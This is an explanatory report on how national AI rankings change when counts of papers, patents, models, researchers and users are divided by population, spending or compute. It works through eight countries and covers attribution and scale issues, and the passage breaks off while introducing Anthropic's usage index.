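# Normalizing National AI Rankings for Population, Spending and Computing Power

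## National AI rankings and what it means to normalize them

A national AI ranking orders countries by their strength in artificial intelligence, or by a proxy for it, such as researchers, papers, patents, AI models, investment or computing hardware. Some rankings use a single count, but the best-known are composite indices, which weight and add several indicators to give each country one score. Universities, news organizations, international bodies and government institutes publish them. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine, which cover from 19 to 193 countries.

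Large countries have more of nearly everything, so a ranking by counts is partly a ranking by size. Normalizing a ranking corrects for this by dividing each count by population, spending or computing power, then sorting the countries again. The new order is often very different. Both rankings can be accurate, but it is misleading to cite one in answer to a question that requires the other.

### The main rankings and who uses them

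The Global AI Vibrancy Tool comes from the AI Index, a project at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The version described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compares 36 countries on 42 indicators. "Vibrancy" means the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. Users can switch between absolute and per-capita values. A later release, described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extends the data through 2024.

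Tortoise Media, a British news organization, publishes the Global AI Index. The fifth edition, from 2024, scores 83 countries on 122 indicators of investment, innovation and implementation. According to the launch notice on SecurityInformed, the index mixes absolute indicators, which Tortoise calls "scale", with indicators relative to population and economy, which it calls "intensity".

The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* mainly measures readiness to adopt AI rather than leadership in inventing it. It scores 174 economies between 0 and 1 for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks.

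China's counterpart is the Global AI Innovation Index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) compiles with Peking University. The 2026 edition covers 46 countries (Xinhua, *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends*, 2026). It has 41 indicators, and the United States has ranked first in all seven years of the index, with China second for the last six (Liu Yin 刘垠, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, 2026). The indicators include a country's total AI computing capacity and its AI patents granted per person, so this index, too, mixes counts with rates.

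Publishers of national AI rankings mention governments more often than any other readers. Stanford's team also wants to reach industry leaders deciding where to invest and people curious about their own country. The IMF lists journalists, academics, think tanks and consulting firms among the users of its index. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, offers governments its own index of national AI capabilities, and one of its stated aims is a methodology that governments endorse.

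Puerta Pereira sees the indices as shared evidence for benchmarking and finding strategic gaps, and repeats Yoav Shoham's argument that without measurement, assessments of AI progress risk staying anecdotal. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, is more critical. He traced the data sources and concepts behind several rankings, including Tortoise's, and found that they borrow heavily from older indices of economic competitiveness and human capital. He argues that this borrowing also brings in a policy prescription, because it frames AI as a contest for talent and leaves out options such as global regulation. His method is better at identifying the policies the rankings imply than at showing which governments adopt them. The choice of denominator can also introduce a prescription without readers noticing. A government that wants to rise in a table of totals should grow its AI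 sector by any means, but to rise in a per-person table it has to grow the sector faster than the population.

The press, meanwhile, mostly reports the rank. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* put India's place in the 2025 Stanford release in its headline. On the IMF's index India stands 72nd and China 31st, with Singapore among the leaders, as the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. (The IMF advises against using its index for ranking at all, because several of its inputs are survey respondents' perceptions.)

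India ranks third on Stanford's list and 72nd on the IMF's partly because Stanford measures how active a country is in AI, while the IMF measures how ready it is to adopt AI across its economy. Population also contributes to the gap. Stanford's list consists largely of counts, such as journal publications, patents, software projects and private investment, and India's population of 1.45 billion helps raise all of them. The IMF's list includes broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants and education spending as a share of GDP, where a large population gives no advantage.

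### Totals, intensities and rescaled scores

A **total**, or absolute measure, is a country's full count or amount of something, such as its AI patents in a year. **Size normalization** divides a total by a measure of size or input to give an **intensity**, or rate, such as AI researchers per 100,000 inhabitants.

Two invented countries show what division does. Norland has 100 million people and Quill has 5 million.

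| | Norland | Quill | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in a year | 20,000 | 3,000 | Norland |
| Population | 100 million | 5 million | |
| Spending on AI research | $10 billion | $2 billion | |
| AI chips in use | 50,000 | 5,000 | |
| Papers per 100,000 people | 20 | 60 | Quill |
| Papers per $1 million | 2.0 | 1.5 | Norland |
| Papers per 100 chips | 40 | 60 | Quill |

Norland publishes almost seven times as many papers as the other country but has twenty times as many people, so it falls behind per person. It spends only five times as much money, so it stays ahead per dollar. In general, if two countries have totals Y₁ and Y₂, with Y₁ the larger, and denominators N₁ and N₂, the first country falls behind after normalization exactly when Y₁/Y₂ is smaller than N₁/N₂.

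Industrial robots are a real example of how normalizing can change a ranking. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece, gives China roughly two million robots in operation and 54% of all those installed worldwide in 2024. Yet China has only 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, against 818 in Singapore and 449 in Germany. Together, China's figures imply a manufacturing workforce of about 120 million, which is why its rate is low despite the large total. The total is more useful for judging where robot makers will find customers, and the rate for judging how automated a typical factory is.

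**Rescaling** converts indicators with different units to a common range, usually 0 to 100 or 0 to 1, so that patents and dollars can be added together. The usual method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest country the top score, and places the rest between them in proportion. Rescaling is easy to confuse with size normalization because both are called "normalization". Stanford and the IMF both rescale this way and call it normalizing, while Puerta Pereira writes of indices that "normalize" data when they express it per capita.

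Rescaling, unlike the other operation, does not correct for a country's size. If the example includes a third country, Tarn, with 1,000 papers, rescaling gives Norland 100 points, Quill about 10.5 and Tarn 0. Norland still gets the full benefit of its size, and the order cannot change, because rescaling only stretches and shifts the numbers. So a phrase like "all indicators are normalized" in an index's documentation doesn't show whether anyone has corrected for size.

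### What each denominator asks

Dividing by population measures how concentrated an activity is among a country's people. The result indicates how common AI skills or AI work are there, but little about how much the country can do in the world. Population is also an imprecise denominator when only some people could take part in the activity, which is why the robot figures above use manufacturing workers. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) uses both totals and per-capita figures in its opening takeaways. It ranks the United States first by its total of 5,427 data centers and singles out South Korea for AI patents per capita. Both statements are fair, but they can't be read as positions in the same ranking.

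Dividing a country's AI output by spending shows how much it gets for its money. The spending counted has to be money that plausibly paid for the output, such as research budgets when the output is papers. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, is also used as a denominator, but it corrects for the size of the economy, much as population corrects for the number of people. A country with a high ratio of AI papers to GDP produces many papers for the size of its economy, though the research may still have been expensive.

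Compute, the field's word for computing power, is the newest of the three denominators. Dividing by it measures how many models, or how capable a model, a country's developers get from the chips they have or from the arithmetic operations they use in training. According to Liu, ISTIC divides an "intelligence index" by the scale of training compute and finds representative Chinese models 30.4% more efficient on average than leading American ones.

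Scores can also be adjusted for countries' circumstances without division. Researchers at the World Bank compare each country's IMF score with the score its economic structure alone would predict, and look for countries that do better. This corrects for a country's starting point without assuming, as division does, that its score should grow in proportion to some other quantity.

### Which numbers can be divided

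Dividing by population, spending or computing power makes sense only if the number being divided is on a **ratio scale**, which has a real zero and on which "twice as much" has a meaning. Counts of AI papers are on a ratio scale because zero means no papers, and 2,000 papers are twice as many as 1,000 whatever unit one counts in. The same is true of people, dollars, chips and arithmetic operations. Temperature in degrees Celsius is not on a ratio scale, because its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

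Many scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, behave like the Celsius scale. Take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. A model that guesses gets about 25%. Is a model at 75% one and a half times as good as a model at 50%, or, counting from the guessing level, twice as good? The scores alone cannot settle it. Ratings of the kind chess players have are worse still, since only the differences between them carry information and their zero is pure convention. (One can of course count the questions a model answered correctly, and that count has a real zero. It is a fact about the test, though, and does not turn into a quantity of intelligence.)

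This matters when someone divides such a score by another quantity. Suppose model P scores 60 points and took 3 units of compute to train, while model Q scores 50 and took 2. P gets 20 points per unit and Q gets 25, so Q looks 25% more efficient. If the scale's designers added 100 points to every score, neither model would change, but Q's advantage would grow to 41%. If they instead subtracted 40 points from the original scores, P would be ahead by a third. The problem is the score's zero point, since compute has a meaningful zero. ISTIC's 30.4% is open to the same objection unless the zero of its intelligence index is also meaningful, and Liu's article does not explain where that zero comes from.

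Composite scores cannot be read as amounts, because rescaling gives a zero to whichever country comes last on an indicator, even if that country has plenty of papers. ISTIC's 2026 scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China therefore do not mean that the United States has 30% more AI. Dividing those scores by population would not give a sensible per-person ranking either. The raw counts have to be divided by population first and then rescaled.

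### From scientific wealth to a per-capita button

Researchers adjusted national output for country size long before AI rankings existed. In 1997, Robert May, then chief scientific adviser to the British government, published "The Scientific Wealth of Nations" in *Science*. He compared countries by their scientific papers and citations, first as shares of the world total and then relative to population and research spending. The United States led by a wide margin on totals, while small, research-heavy countries such as Switzerland and Sweden ranked highest per person.

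David King, who succeeded May as chief adviser, returned to the subject in *Nature* in 2004 with "The Scientific Impact of Nations". He compared 31 countries that together accounted for nearly all of the world's most cited papers. One of his charts plotted citations per unit of GDP ("citation intensity") against GDP per person ("wealth intensity"). The chart shows a country's scientific output relative to its economy and its wealth as two separate numbers, an advantage that later rankings often lack.

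AI got its own rankings two decades after May's article. Puerta Pereira traces them to a 2017 proposal by Shoham for an index of AI activity and progress, which led to the first AI Index later that year. The project surveyed more than 140 readers in 2020 and found a general interest in comparing countries. In response, *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) announced a revamped Vibrancy Tool with up to 26 countries and 22 indicators, which users could weight as they liked. One button limited the tool to absolute metrics and another to per-capita ones. Comparing the results was probably the quickest way to see how much a country's rank owed to its size. The switch in the 2024 version serves the same purpose.

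### Eight countries for comparison

The rest of this report uses the same eight countries for comparison. They include the two largest producers of AI, the world's two most populous countries, and three small, rich states whose positions change most when rankings are calculated per person. The figures below are approximate World Bank data for 2024, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Country | Population (millions) | GDP (US$ trillions) | GDP per person (US$) |
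|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 29 | 86,000 |
| China | 1,409 | 18.7 | 13,300 |
| India | 1,451 | 3.9 | 2,700 |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 3.6 | 53,000 |
| South Korea | 52 | 1.9 | 36,000 |
| Singapore | 6.0 | 0.55 | 91,000 |
| Switzerland | 9.0 | 0.94 | 104,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 10.9 | 0.54 | 49,000 |

India has about 240 times as many people as Singapore but only about seven times the GDP. If India published 50 times as many AI papers, it would have far fewer papers per person than Singapore but far more per dollar of GDP. China has more people than the United States but a smaller GDP. If both countries published the same number of papers, the American rate per person would be about four times the Chinese rate, while China's rate per dollar of GDP would be roughly 50 percent higher.

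## Counting papers, people and models, and crediting them to a country

Population and GDP, the usual denominators, are fairly well measured, but the numerators are measured less reliably. Nobody keeps an official register of AI papers or researchers, so whoever counts them has to decide what qualifies as AI and which country gets the credit. Errors in the count distort the rate by the same proportion, so a database that misses a third of a country's AI papers understates that country's papers per person by a third.

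The table gives the latest totals for the eight countries. The notable-model counts come from the revised version of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The other columns come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), that report's chapter as first published in April. "Missing" means that Stanford published no figure, not that the figure is zero.

| Country | Share of world AI papers, 2024 | Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | AI patents granted, 2024 | Notable AI models, 2025 | Top AI authors and inventors, 2025 |
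|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.3% | 46 | 15,920 | 59 | 220,520 |
| China | 17.8% | 41 | 97,990 | 35 | missing |
| India | 7.6% | 4 | 530 | missing | 50,460 |
| United Kingdom | missing | 9 | ≈410 | 1 | 34,370 |
| South Korea | missing | missing | ≈7,400 | 8 | 5,960 |
| Singapore | missing | 6 | ≈80 | 1 | 6,610 |
| Switzerland | missing | 7 | ≈20 | missing | 9,980 |
| United Arab Emirates | missing | missing | missing | missing | 3,090 |

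The patent totals marked ≈ are Stanford's published rates per 100,000 inhabitants multiplied by population. The same calculation gives about 15,900 patents for the United States. This is closer to the 15,920 in Stanford's chart than to the 15,290 in its text, so the text figure probably has two digits swapped.

### Papers and citations

Stanford takes its papers from OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million research publications. A program scans the titles and abstracts of the computer science papers for about 2,400 AI topics, adds papers whose wording is close to those topics, and drops poor matches. For 2024, it found about 258,000 AI papers, or 41% of all computer science publications in the database.

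The count covers only English-language papers, which presumably lowers the totals for China and South Korea more than Britain's. It also leaves out research that companies don't publish, which probably lowers the United States' total most. It may also miss a hospital's paper on reading X-rays with a neural network if OpenAlex classifies the paper as medicine.

The biggest gap, though, is in the country labels. OpenAlex works out a paper's country from its authors' institutions, and 39% of the 2024 papers have no country. Stanford HAI attributes the recent jump in the unlabelled share to changes in how completely the database records affiliations. India leads the United States in the table by about a quarter of a percentage point, so even a slightly uneven split of the unlabelled papers could reverse their order. Some of the three-point fall in the American share in 2024 may also come from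 a change in labelling rather than in research.

Citations are supposed to identify influential papers. Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations for 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. The United States has a much larger share of citations than of papers. But papers from 2024 have had little time to collect citations, and the early ones may go mostly to well-known authors.

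Stanford also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Its researchers start with the top 150 in OpenAlex, compare the citation data with Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and cut the list to 100 by hand. Between 2021 and 2024, the American count fell from 64 to 46 while China's rose from 33 to 41. The list is too short to rank small countries reliably. Singapore has six papers on it, so two more or two fewer would change its total by a third.

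### One paper, three countries

If a paper has two authors in the United States, two in China and one in Singapore, whole counting gives each country one full paper. **Fractional counting** splits a single credit among the countries, either equally (a third each) or in proportion to their authors (0.4 for the United States, 0.4 for China and 0.2 for Singapore).

Stanford uses whole counting, so in 2024 the ten places in its chart received a total of 155 credits from a list of 100 papers. The chart counts Hong Kong as a separate place.

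It is less clear how Stanford calculated the shares of all AI papers. They add up to exactly 100% once the unlabelled papers are included, which would not happen if Stanford had divided whole counts by the number of papers. It seems to have divided them by the total number of credits instead. Multiplying China's 17.8% by 258,000 would therefore not give the number of Chinese papers, which is why that column of the table lists shares.

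Whole counting favours small countries because more of their papers have foreign co-authors. A researcher in Singapore has fewer potential collaborators at home than one in the United States and is more likely to look abroad. The invented countries of the previous section show how much this can matter. Norland publishes 20,000 papers and Quill 3,000. Suppose that a fifth of Norland's papers and four fifths of Quill's have authors in one other country, and that each such paper is worth half a credit:

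- Norland keeps 16,000 full credits and gets 2,000 from its shared papers, for a total of 18,000.
- Quill keeps 600 and gets 1,200 from shared papers, for a total of 1,800.

Norland loses 10% of its count and Quill loses 40%. Quill's papers per person fall from three times Norland's to twice Norland's.

Whole counting is still the right way to count the papers a country's researchers took part in. Fractional counting is better for shares of world output, because the credits add up to the number of papers. It is partly arbitrary too, since an equal split gives the team that ran the project no more credit than a colleague who lent it a dataset. But a small country's high rate is much more convincing if it stays high under fractional counting.

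### Patents

Stanford's patent data come from PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database. Stanford searches titles and abstracts for AI terms and adds patents with AI-related classification codes. It then groups patents into families, so that an invention patented in five countries counts once. For 2024, it counts about 131,000 granted AI patents, roughly three quarters of them Chinese.

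Stanford HAI's report credits a patent to the country whose patent office published the earliest grant, according to its appendix. This is an odd rule for a measure of national strength, because it ignores where the inventors live or work. If engineers in Zurich get their first grant from the American office, Stanford counts an American patent. A grant from the European Patent Office doesn't seem to count for Switzerland either, because Stanford's data lists that office separately.

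So Switzerland's total of about 20 patents mostly measures how rarely inventors file first at the Swiss office, and it is poor evidence about Swiss inventors. By Stanford's other count, the country has almost 10,000 top AI authors and inventors. The rule probably distorts the totals for China and South Korea less if most of their inventors file at home first, but the American total must include many inventions by foreign firms that want protection in the American market.

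Patents also differ in value, and national offices differ in what they will grant. Stanford HAI tries to measure value by counting citations from later patents. American patents receive 52% of these citations, which Stanford contrasts with the 12% American share of patents. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the citations are to patents from 2010 to 2024, while the 12% is for 2024 alone. The American share of grants was 43% in 2015, and those older patents have had longer to collect citations.

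It is better to compare patents of the same age. After ten years, about 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. This suggests a real difference in influence, although patents tend to cite others from the same country, and citation habits vary.

### Notable models

Counts of AI models usually come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It keeps a database of several thousand models and marks some as notable. A **notable model** has to meet at least one of the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation:

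- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognized benchmark;
- historical significance comparable to the above;
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

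(A shorter description elsewhere on Epoch AI's website still puts the citation threshold at 1,000.)

The cost criterion gets harder to meet as the most expensive models get more expensive. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone. A country could drop out of this category even if its developers spend the same amount every year.

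Epoch AI's staff find models by following news coverage, benchmarks and releases from the main laboratories. They aim to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. When a model comes in several sizes, they prefer the version that used the most computing power. The dataset does not include every model. In a study of Chinese training compute, Epoch AI used its full dataset because Chinese models had historically been less likely to be marked notable.

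The delay is large enough to change published figures. The April version of Stanford's chapter used a copy of Epoch's database dated 12 February 2026 and listed 50 notable models for the United States in 2025, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. The revised report uses a copy from 22 April and lists 59, 35 and 8. The ratio between the United States and China hardly changed, but South Korea's total grew by 60% in ten weeks. Singapore, absent from the first chart, now has one model.

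Comparing the latest year with earlier ones is risky because models are added to the counts later. In its previous edition, Stanford HAI (2025) counted 40 American, 15 Chinese and 3 European models for 2024, or 58 together. The 2026 report shows 98 models for the same year. Some of the extra 40 come from the rest of the world, but most are probably late entries. The revised 2026 report still states that fewer notable models appeared in 2025 than in 2024. That was true of the April figures, which showed 95 models for 2025 and 98 for 2024, but 102 are now listed for 2025.

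### Where a model comes from

Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Are its models British?

Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where an author of the accompanying paper is affiliated with an institution. This is whole counting again, and the eight places in Stanford's chart for 2025 have 107 credits in total for 102 models. By this rule, a model with authors in London and California should count for both Britain and the United States. In its separate ranking of organizations, Stanford puts DeepMind's work under Google.

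The numbers don't fit the rule very well. Google has 14 notable models for 2025 and the United Kingdom has one. If Stanford had looked at individual authors in every case, Britain would presumably have more. The likely explanation is that Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the database's fields, defines a model's country by the developing organization, not the authors. Epoch can label organizations with ties to several countries "Multinational". It also treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as three different organizations, so users of its data can separate what Stanford's organization ranking combines.

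Britain looks much stronger in another Epoch AI count, which covers large-scale models, those trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. The United Kingdom has 42 and the whole European Union 45. These totals are not directly comparable with Britain's one notable model in 2025, because they cover several years and use a different entry requirement. Google DeepMind probably accounts for a good part of the 42.

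Other users of Epoch's data credit multinational models in different ways. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* can count one model for several countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides a multinational model's training compute equally among its countries, so the world total stays correct.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose that ten of Google's 14 models came from teams in both London and California, and that Britain currently gets no credit for them.

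| Rule for the ten models | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to the parent company's country | 59 | 1 |
| Whole credit to both countries | 59 | 11 |
| Half a credit to each | 54 | 6 |

The American total changes by less than a tenth, but Britain's rises from one to eleven, which would put it third, ahead of South Korea. The parent company's country is the natural choice for a claim about who controls a model. The team's location is better for a claim about where the skills are, and a British total of one is hard to defend in that case.

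### Researchers and workers

The last column of the table comes from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent. It identifies people by what they have produced, such as research papers, contributions to data repositories and new models, so it excludes those who only apply existing tools. Zeki has identified 658,000 people outside China this way.

One of Stanford HAI's headline findings is that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but this dataset can't show that because it has no figure for China, the most obvious rival. The numbers for some other Asian countries also look low. Zeki counts 48,520 people in Germany and only 6,280 in Japan, which has a considerably larger population. It counts fewer in South Korea than in Singapore, although South Korea received about 7,400 AI patents in a single year. Zeki gathers its information from the open web and data vendors, and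 thin coverage of Japanese and Korean sources could explain part of these low counts.

Zeki assigns people to the country where they work. When someone's career record stops without an end date, Zeki assumes they are still there, so its data can miss recent moves. Other counts might use the place of study. An engineer with a first degree from India, a doctorate from Switzerland and a job in Singapore could count for any of the three. Place of study is better for judging what a country's universities produce, while place of work is better for judging what talent is available to its employers and government. The choice matters most for India, which had the largest net outflow of AI authors and inventors in Zeki's 2025 data, and for the United States, which had the largest net inflow.

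LinkedIn covers a much wider group. It has more than 1.3 billion members, and it classes them as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. Members enter the skills themselves, so the count depends partly on how they describe their work. Coverage also varies by country. The sample of 48 countries and territories that LinkedIn supplies to Stanford leaves out mainland China but includes the other seven countries in the table.

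LinkedIn's "AI talent concentration" also divides by the number of LinkedIn members in a country, not by population. The US figure, for example, is 0.88% of American LinkedIn members. Two countries could each have 10 million people and 20,000 AI specialists, all of them on LinkedIn. If the first has 5 million LinkedIn members and the second has 1 million, their concentrations are 0.4% and 2%. The second appears to have five times the concentration of AI talent, though both have the same number of specialists per inhabitant. LinkedIn advises caution with these figures for this reason.

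## Dividing by population

A rate per 100,000 people is a count divided by the population and multiplied by 100,000. Zeki counts 9,980 top AI authors and inventors in Switzerland, which has about 9.04 million inhabitants. That is 0.0011 per inhabitant, or 110 per 100,000. Multiplying by 100,000 makes the rate easier to read without changing the order of countries. The order can change depending on which of several meanings of "population" the denominator uses.

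### Which population

Most rankings divide by all residents, because every country publishes that number. That total includes children and pensioners, who rarely write AI papers, so having many of either lowers a country's rate. Dividing by the working-age population, usually people aged 15 to 64, removes this effect.

Dividing by working-age population instead of total population can reverse a ranking. Stanford HAI gives the United Arab Emirates 28.4 top AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants and France 27.5, a lead of about 3% for the Emirates. But roughly four fifths of people in the Emirates are of working age, because so many moved there to work, compared with roughly three fifths in France. Per 100,000 people of working age, the Emirates have about 35 authors and inventors and France about 46. The second comparison is better for judging how common AI skills are among people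 who could have them, because it leaves out pensioners.

The labour force is narrower still, since it includes only people who have a job or are looking for one. It leaves out many students and is smaller in countries where few women do paid work, which raises those countries' rates even if they have no more AI specialists. LinkedIn's "talent concentration" divides by its number of members, which is a worse choice for comparing countries because membership varies so much between them.

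Dividing the number of AI researchers by the number of all researchers measures how much a country specializes in AI. A country with 300 AI researchers among 1,000 researchers scores 30%, and one with 50,000 among 500,000 scores 10%. The first country is more specialized, though it has far fewer researchers.

The denominator has to cover the same people as the numerator. Zeki counts everyone who works in Singapore, including foreigners on temporary passes, so its count should be divided by the total population of about 6 million, which gives 110 authors and inventors per 100,000 people. Singapore also publishes a resident population of about 4.2 million, which excludes those foreigners. Dividing by that figure would wrongly raise the rate to about 158, far ahead of Switzerland.

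### Eight countries by total and by rate

The table shows rates for the eight countries. The numbers in brackets are each country's rank by total, then by rate, among the countries that have a figure. The model counts are the revised ones. "Top-100 papers" are among the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024.

| Country | AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, 2025 | AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | Notable models per 10 million people, 2025 | Top-100 papers per 10 million people, 2024 |
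|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.8 (1 → 3) | 4.7 (2 → 3) | 1.73 (1 → 1) | 1.4 (1 → 3) |
| China | missing | 7.0 (1 → 2) | 0.25 (2 → 4) | 0.3 (2 → 5) |
| India | 3.5 (2 → 7) | 0.04 (4 → 7) | missing | 0.03 (6 → 6) |
| United Kingdom | 49.6 (3 → 4) | 0.6 (5 → 5) | 0.14 (4= → 5) | 1.3 (3 → 4) |
| South Korea | 11.5 (6 → 6) | 14.3 (3 → 1) | 1.55 (3 → 3) | missing |
| Singapore | 109.5 (5 → 2) | 1.3 (6 → 4) | 1.66 (4= → 2) | 9.9 (5 → 1) |
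| Switzerland | 110.5 (4 → 1) | 0.2 (7 → 6) | missing | 7.7 (4 → 2) |
| United Arab Emirates | 28.4 (7 → 5) | missing | missing | missing |

**Researchers.** Switzerland and Singapore lead Stanford's list with about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants. Singapore would overtake Switzerland with 57 more authors and inventors, so it makes sense to treat the two as tied. The United States has 22 times as many authors and inventors as Switzerland but ranks eighth per capita, just behind Denmark.

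Stanford's chart shows only the 15 highest rates, the lowest of which is Italy's, at 22.43. Totals elsewhere in the chapter imply rates below Italy's for several other countries, including South Korea and India. The chapter gives totals for just 21 countries, so its data support Stanford's claim that Switzerland and Singapore "lead the world" only among those countries. Luxembourg, which ranks second for patents per person, is not one of them.

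Nor is China, but some arithmetic indicates where it stands. To match the American rate, China would need about 914,000 top authors and inventors, far more than the roughly 523,000 in those 21 countries combined, so it is very probably behind the United States per person. It would need only about 16 per 100,000 people to have more than the United States in total, which is quite plausible.

**Patents.** South Korea received the most AI patents per person in 2024, with 14.3 per 100,000 inhabitants, followed by Luxembourg with 12.3 and China with 7.0. The chapter's text mistakenly prints these rates as percentages. Luxembourg's rate comes from only about 80 patents, and small countries' rates can change sharply from year to year.

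China leads the United States by about 6 to 1 in total patents and by 1.5 to 1 per person, so its large population explains much of the lead but not all of it. Dividing by population does not correct for the weaker citation record of Chinese patents, which remains a reason to doubt their value.

South Korea ranks first of seven for patents but sixth of seven for authors and inventors. The rate for authors and inventors is less reliable because Zeki's coverage of Korean sources may be thin.

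China publishes 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States, but the United States publishes about 1.7 times as many per person. India publishes slightly more than the United States in total, but only about a quarter as many per person. These ratios assume that the 39% of papers without a country label come from the three countries in the same proportions as the labelled ones.

The list of most-cited papers favours small countries much more strongly. Singapore has six papers on the list, each counted in full under whole counting, and its rate per person is about seven times the American rate. The United Kingdom's rate is nearly as high as that of the United States.

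**Models.** In Stanford's April figures, the United States had 50 notable models for 2025 and China had 30, a lead of 1.7 to 1. Per 10 million people, that is 1.47 American models and 0.21 Chinese ones, a lead of about 7 to 1. There is a shortcut for calculations like this:

ratio of rates = ratio of totals × inverse ratio of populations

China has 4.14 times as many people as the United States, so a US lead of 1.67 to 1 becomes 6.9 to 1 per person. Stanford HAI's revised counts make almost no difference to this ratio.

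The 7 to 1 ratio is hard to interpret, though. To match the American rate at its present population, China would need to produce about 244 notable models a year, more than twice the 102 that the whole world produced in 2025. A developer needs roughly the same team and hardware for a given model whether its country has 50 million people or a billion, and any number of people can use the model once it is out. A larger population therefore doesn't need more notable models in the way it needs more doctors. The 1.7 to 1 ratio is the better summary of the two countries' output.

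The United States also has the most models per person of the eight countries, so normalizing does not always put a small country first. But Singapore is just behind with a single model, and a second would give it nearly twice as many per person as the United States.

### Adoption is already a rate

Some measures already account for population size. The best-known one for AI use is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, during a given period.

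Microsoft starts with anonymized usage records from its own software and adjusts them for each country's mix of operating systems and devices, its internet access and its population, according to the company's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that the records come from more than a billion Windows devices. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on how well Microsoft can infer what people do on phones and computers that don't run Windows.

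The 2026 AI Index used Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, which put Singapore at 61% and the United States in 24th place at 28.3%. Microsoft has since released estimates for two more quarters.

| Country | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% (1st) | 70.1% (1st) | 73.3% (1st) |
| Singapore | 60.9% (2nd) | 63.4% (2nd) | 64.3% (2nd) |
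| South Korea | 30.7% (18th) | 37.1% (16th) | 40.6% (12th) |
| United States | 28.3% (24th) | 31.3% (21st) | 33.0% (21st) |

The newest figures for the Emirates and Singapore come from a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. The newest South Korean figure comes from Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, and the American one from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), which still gives the first-quarter figure of 70.1% for the Emirates. In the first quarter, Britain ranked eighth at 42.2% and Switzerland 14th at 37.8%.

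In an earlier Microsoft table, 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. If about two thirds of each country's population is of working age, China had roughly 145 million users, more than twice the roughly 60 million in the United States, despite its much lower rate. The Chinese figure is among the weaker ones because, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes, coverage is thin in parts of the country.

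A survey can produce a very different ranking. The Bank of Korea found that 66.5% of South Korean workers use generative AI in their jobs, against 43% in the United States, which would put South Korea first among major countries (송, *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서*, 2026). The bank surveyed 16,342 employed people aged 18 to 64 in August and September 2026 (Telecompaper, *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited*, 2026).

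South Korea ranks first in one table and 12th in the other partly because the bank divides by people with jobs and Microsoft divides by everyone of working age. Roughly 70% of working-age South Koreans have a job, so if nobody else in the country used AI, the bank's 66.5% would become about 47% of the working-age population. That is much closer to Microsoft's 40.6%, but it is a minimum, since students and others without jobs use AI too. The remaining gap must have other causes. The bank's survey took place a few months later and relied on people's own accounts of what they do, while Microsoft extrapolates from data from its software.

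The choice of denominator also affects how large the gap between rich and poor countries looks. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft put AI use at 27.5% of the population in the "Global North" and 15.4% in the "Global South", a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. It also reports that 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South have internet access. Dividing by people with internet access gives about 31% and 23%, and the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1. Much of the gap in AI use is therefore a gap in internet access. The second ratio is useful for comparing how keen connected people are on AI, but it is a bad measure of who benefits from AI because it leaves out the people who are cut off from it entirely.

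### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, publishes a different measure of use. The Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) compares how much a country uses Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service, with the size of its working-age population:

AUI = country's share of all Claude.ai use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

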